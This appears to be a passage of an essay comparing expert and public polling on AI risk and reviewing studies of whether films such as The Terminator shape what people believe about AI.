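| Chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year by which AI probably succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share who expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
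| Share who expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Share who expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The experts think a serious accident or attack is almost twice as likely as the public does, but they are also more hopeful. The public expects AI to improve more slowly (second row), which may explain both differences, since weaker AI would do less good and less harm. The panel's health forecasts fit this explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly, but 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. The public also expects rapid progress to save lives, but fewer than the experts expect.

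This doesn't explain why so many people expect AI to do more harm than good overall. Distrust may be part of the reason, since 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Concern about jobs is probably another, since 64% of the public in Pew's comparison thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts strongly favoured targeted remedies such as retraining workers, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. People who doubt that they will share in the gains have good reason to be less enthusiastic than those who study or sell the technology.

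The institute's public panel is also more hopeful than most Americans. Its 42% is far above the 17% in Pew's comparison and the 16% that Landymore cites from Pew's 2026 survey in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*. The panel consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the population, but weighting by age or education doesn't correct for their interest in forecasting. The true gap in expected benefits is therefore probably nearer to Pew's 39 points than to the institute's 15.

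### Which harms people fear, and how much they care

The two groups differ less about the kind of harm to expect. Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In 2023, the AI researchers also put human misuse near the top of their concerns. When they rated 11 possible developments over the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using it to control their people. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about misinformation, roughly twice the share concerned about the end of the human race.

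People can worry about runaway AI and still name misuse when made to choose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from mid-September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The researchers had doubts about the step in the argument that matters most for loss of control. Of 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, the median researcher rated only one below an even chance, which was taking "actions to attain power".

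The public seems least alarmed about AI when ranking it against other issues. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with 5% of everyone else. Rounding could change these figures a little, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading political issue.

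Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Some respondents may also have answered without much thought. The Yahoo News poll fits either explanation, since most respondents thought AI would probably destroy humanity, but 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

People are much more willing to support rules on AI than to rank it as a top issue. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When offered four choices about the pace of powerful AI, 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. People who name AI as a top issue have to leave out something like prices or health care, but they can support a rule without giving up another priority.

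Many researchers seemed similarly reluctant in 2023 to work on AI safety themselves, although 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. After reading Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Most thought it harder than other problems, but they generally did not think it more valuable to work on.

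### Before and after September 2026

Few published polls included the same question before and after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation set off a wider alarm. The best match is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. At the end of September, 53% of Americans expected more harm and 34% expected more good, little changed from the university's March poll. Three weeks of headlines about extinction seem to have had almost no effect on this opinion, but the question could easily miss a new fear of catastrophe because it is about daily life.

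Americans' general opinion of AI had worsened well before then. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rises from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, then stays between 50% and 52% through June 2026, the latest survey. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center also found little change shortly before the alarm. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country in early 2026, and Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports 39% that summer, a difference small enough to be chance. In a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, covered by Semafor, however, the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly four in ten in 2026.

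Polls taken just after the alarm show widespread worry. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (16 September 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of that outcome. Without an earlier poll that used the same wording, it is unclear how much of this worry was new.

The clearest change is that the subject has become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about this outcome rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks "very serious".

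The divide between the parties had started to open before President Trump called the alarm a hoax, though his remark, made only days before that second poll, may have widened it. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies, found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. By the following March, YouGov had found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned about technology ending the human race. The questions differ, so nobody can date the change exactly. The parties still agree to some extent about regulation. In Annenberg's survey from early 2026, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little.

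### Does knowing more make people less worried?

The polls give little support to the idea that people fear AI mainly because they misunderstand it. If that were so, those with more experience of AI should be less worried. In an early YouGov poll on the causes of human extinction, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs reports 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, compared with 36% overall. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, people who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as everyone else (43% and 41%).

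These findings don't prove that knowledge causes worry. Frequent users may differ from other people in age or education, and those who say they know a great deal may overestimate their knowledge. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI's risks tended to give higher probabilities, but, as with Field's respondents, they may have held that opinion before they became interested.

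One way around this is to question the same people before and after they hear the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of this kind from a Harvard University event in March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. The 89 people who completed both questionnaires estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continued unimpeded, and stated how confident they were and how high a priority the problem should be.

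The study is weak evidence about the public. People who go to a talk about a book with that title are already interested in the danger, and Soares, who helped run the survey, co-wrote the book. Answers given right after a talk may also reflect politeness or the mood in the room, and may not last.

Kestin and Soares compare their results with those of Grace and colleagues, but the word "unimpeded" in the Harvard question makes the comparison unreliable. Someone might think there is an even chance that governments will step in, and that the risk is 20% if they don't and zero if they do. That person would answer 10% to the 2023 question and 20% to the Harvard one. The Harvard audience also chose from ranges rather than giving a number, so the median is less precise than it looks.

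The polls have a more basic limitation as evidence of misunderstanding, because they rarely ask people how they think AI would cause extinction. A voter who imagines Skynet and one who imagines an AI with a badly chosen goal would both tell *The Argument* that extinction is likely.

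## Whether films change what people believe about AI

If many voters do imagine Skynet, films are an obvious possible cause. Reynolds writes that the *Terminator* series has helped shape the public's idea of AI "gone astray" for almost forty years, and quotes Timnit Gebru, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, on pop culture's "huge power to shape peoples' thinking". People who say this may mean that films make the public more worried about AI, or that films make the public worry about the wrong thing, such as a machine that hates people. Researchers have mostly tested whether films increase worry, and have found little sign that they do.

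### Who has seen the films, and what they remember

Most people have had the chance to be influenced by films about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey by Blumberg in which 58% of respondents got information about AI from films, television and social media. That figure combines fiction with television news and friends' posts, so it is a poor measure of what people learn from films.

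*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 Americans from spring 2020. Asked about each source separately, about 46% said they got information about AI from entertainment and 47% from the news, and many named both. But more respondents called the *Terminator* films' portrayal of AI unrealistic (49%) than realistic (35%).

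Few people mention films when asked an open question about AI. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 Americans for the first thing that AI brought to mind (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and ten named HAL or *2001*. Many more, 29%, mentioned robots. Some of them may have been picturing robots from films, so these figures probably understate how much people have absorbed from films.

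In a survey by Nader and colleagues, 228 respondents ticked "take over the world" as something AI can do, and only 87 ticked "feel emotion". Even if all 87 also ticked "take over the world", at least 141 people thought AI could take over without feeling emotion. This fits badly with the belief that films have taught people to expect a machine that feels and hates. The researchers also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to small discussion groups at the University of Texas. Only one participant thought such a disaster realistic, and that person expected it to result from a misspecified goal, with an AI that is "extremely stupid" in some way destroying the world while "trying to optimize some product".

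### Eight stories about AI

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested how well the British public knew eight common stories about AI and how much they believed them. Two of them had drawn up the list for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* from 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. The list pairs four hopes with four fears, such as the hope of a life free of work with the fear of becoming useless. The survey had 1,078 respondents, weighted to match the UK population. Those who had never heard of AI skipped these questions. The others rated how they felt about each story and how likely they thought it was on ten-point scales, and the table counts only answers in the three points at the relevant end of each scale.

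| Story | What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Improve medicine so much that people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease | Do more everyday tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
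| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | Make people prefer its company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the armed forces with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

The four stories that most people had heard are also the four that most people thought likely. The survey can't show why, because it collected all its answers at one time. Hearing a story may often make it believable, writers and journalists may prefer stories that already seem believable, or real events, such as automation in factories, may make a story both common and credible.

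Whether people had already heard a story explains their concern about it less well. Only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer AI's company, but 51% were concerned about it, as many as were concerned about losing jobs and relationships to machines.

For the "uprising" result, respondents saw a statement about computers becoming more powerful than people, which Turing and Good also expected. It did not mention revolt, robots or hatred. So the 30% who thought it likely may have had *The Terminator* in mind, or may have agreed with some of the experts. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI in their own words. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title closely matches the question they had been asked, and two named *The Terminator*.

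### Viewing habits and beliefs

Nader and colleagues found that people who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world, which is evidence against films being a strong influence. People who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically were slightly more likely to think so (24%) than people who thought it unrealistic (19%). They report this difference as statistically significant, but a gap of five points between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be chance. The people who found the portrayals realistic were also more often optimistic about AI's future, which would be surprising if believing the films made people afraid.

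Even a large gap wouldn't show that films caused the belief. Someone who already expects AI to take over will find Skynet more realistic. An interest in technology might also lead a person to watch science fiction and read about the risks of AI.

Interviewing the same people twice is a better test, because opinions they form later can't affect what they watched earlier. Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of their respondents again after six months. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, funding and banning it. The amount of science fiction people watched predicted neither their support in March nor any change by the autumn. Those who had thought of a film when asked about AI were no more opposed to it than anyone else.

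Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among frequent viewers, predicted support in the autumn was about 1.8 for those who regularly talked about technology with people they knew and 2.7 for those who never did. Among people who watched little science fiction, talking made almost no difference. Following technology news had the opposite effect. Frequent viewers who followed it were more favourable than non-viewers who did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that fans mostly discuss the menacing machines, while the mainly positive news makes those machines seem far-fetched. That is plausible, but together these combinations explained less than 1% of the variation in support.

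The study might hide a real effect because its question about "science fiction shows and movies" covers both Data, the likeable android in *Star Trek*, and Skynet. If friendly machines make some viewers more favourable to AI and hostile ones make others less so, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

### Experiments

Experimenters can avoid the problem of direction by deciding at random who sees what. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they summarise in Good Authority, a political science publication. They tested whether science fiction explained public opposition to autonomous weapons, the subject of *Slaughterbots*. They called the weapons "killer robots" for only some respondents. They also asked respondents which popular films and series they had seen. Half the sample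 got this question before the questions about weapons and half got it afterwards, so that only the first half had films in mind when they gave their opinions.

Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but only among the keenest fans was opposition stronger if they had answered the film questions first. Films may not have caused the fans' greater opposition, since people who worry about technology may seek out science fiction. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because Young and Carpenter controlled who received it, but a result that appears in only one part of a sample is more likely to be due to chance. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the words "killer robots" did not change support for a ban.

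This experiment tested the effect of remembering films, not of watching them. It also concerned weapons, which people may oppose even if the weapons always obey orders. Most respondents gave moral or tactical reasons for their opposition, and few cited science fiction.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues had Americans read a text that presented AI either as a source of social progress or as a Pandora's box. The text came with a picture of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film machines, or with no picture. The text about progress produced more support for AI. According to Brewer and colleagues' later summary, support was highest when that text came with a harmless picture and lowest when the Pandora's box text came with a machine such as Skynet. This is the best evidence that the pictures in newspapers matter, and it suggests that a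 picture of the Terminator has more effect above a warning about AI than above a cheerful article.

Factual warnings can change opinions without fiction. In the first half of 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Afterwards, the readers were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be with and without a real change, were about 147,000 for the question about society and 37 for the one about testing. The results were inconclusive for the question about whether people might lose control of AI, which is closest to the subject of the films.

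Another 718 people in the experiment read neutral explanations of AI. Half the texts used human-like wording, such as the remark that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and half avoided it. The wording had little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures, and the result for the last was unclear. This weakens the idea that any hint of a human-like machine is enough to mislead readers. It doesn't rule out an effect from films, because fiction presents machines as persons far more vividly than a few verbs can.

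Fiction can influence attitudes on other subjects. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics, although most commentators expected them to. An AI film might likewise affect attitudes that researchers have not thought to measure.

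### The tone of the news

News coverage of AI is often optimistic. Eric Horvitz, who set up the AAAI panel in 2008, and Ethan Fast analyzed about thirty years of *New York Times* articles in a study that Kelley and colleagues cite. They found consistently more optimism than pessimism, although worries about losing control had grown in the later years. Brewer and colleagues studied 114 reports that American newspapers and television channels published between March and October 2020, and found that 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a Pandora's box.

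Their respondents had the opposite emphasis, with 13% mentioning dangers and 9% mentioning progress when asked what came to mind. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to mention dangers. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both dangers and benefits.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of headlines in major newspapers before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The study found more coverage and more negative sentiment afterwards, especially in regional papers.

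There is less evidence about the Terminator pictures that researchers complain of. Cave and colleagues mention their use in tabloids, and *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots* mentions their use in the popular press generally, but neither gives a count. Cave and colleagues were surprised to find that people with less education and income were less likely to have heard the "uprising" story than better-off respondents (39% compared with 47%). They associate the first group with tabloid reading, so one might expect it to know the story best if the tabloids' pictures were very influential.

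### Other reasons to worry

Americans' concern about AI jumped after ChatGPT appeared, when *The Terminator* was already almost forty years old. An influence that has hardly changed for decades can't by itself explain a sudden rise. Several more recent influences could, though old films may have affected how people understood the new technology.

Some fears about AI can be explained without films, most obviously the fear of losing jobs. Euronews (2026) reports a King's College London survey in which the public, workers and students felt more fear than excitement about AI. Bobby Duffy, a co-author, linked this to AI's expected effect on jobs, particularly entry-level ones. In the earlier survey by Nader and colleagues, nearly three times as many people thought AI could replace human jobs as thought it could take over the world. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) identifies 86 fears that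 Americans described in their own words, including faked videos, AI's energy use and the copying of creative work.

Using chatbots might also change what people think of AI, but a single conversation seems to do little. In April 2023, when many people had not yet tried a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues had some of their 220 participants talk briefly with one for the study *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*. The conversation affected feelings about the chatbot itself but not about AI in general. Months of use may have a larger effect.

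Distrust of companies and governments may also shape what people believe about AI. Almost 62% of the British respondents in *Scary Robots* felt unable to influence how AI develops, and one replied, "Who is going to ask me?" Euronews describes a campaign to boycott ChatGPT that grew after OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to let the American military use its AI. The campaign's supporters object to what known organisations are doing, which is a different concern from the fear that a machine will become conscious.

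Finally, people may be worried because experts tell them to be. At the Harvard book event, Kestin and Soares found that the audience's average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% in about an hour. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. The average rose most, by 12 points, among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The study had no comparison group, but the rise is consistent with the results of Hou and colleagues and of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines.

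### How large the effect could be

The figures from Brewer and colleagues give a rough upper limit on any loss of support for AI linked to watching science fiction. Each step up in viewing frequency went with a change of +0.02 in later support, with a standard error of 0.03, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as about −0.04. Three steps separate the people who watched least from those who watched nearly every day, so the largest loss of support that fits the data is about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is very small, but the estimate covers only six months in the lives of adults who had mostly seen these films years before, and it would not capture a stronger effect in childhood.

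The data in the studies of films and viewing habits also date from before ChatGPT, when most people had little experience of AI to compare with what they saw on screen. If Drezner is right that people draw on films because they have few real examples, the influence of films should have weakened as real examples became common. But films may still have an influence that none of these studies measured. A person can be no more worried about AI after watching films and still misunderstand a warning by Hinton or Coxon because they expect it to be about robots.

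A better experiment would measure that misunderstanding directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *Terminator 2*, a film in which a machine does harm by following a badly chosen goal, a documentary about the real warnings, or a thriller without any AI. Everyone would then read the same short warning by a computer scientist and explain in their own words what the danger is and what would cause it. Graders who did not know which film each person had seen would record any mention of hatred, consciousness or robot bodies that was not in the warning. Participants would also estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They would answer all the questions again three months later, because an effect that disappears by then could hardly explain what the public believes.

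The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 27% of those who watched the thriller think AI will probably cause extinction, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 32% after *Terminator 2*. They would need about 1,300 people in each group. If only 62% came back for the second round, as in Brewer and colleagues' study, they would have to start with about 2,100 in each group, or 8,400 altogether.

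Most adults have already seen a film of this kind, so the experiment would measure the effect of seeing another. To measure the effect of the first, researchers would have to follow several thousand children who had not yet seen one, and compare those who later watched such films with those who didn't.
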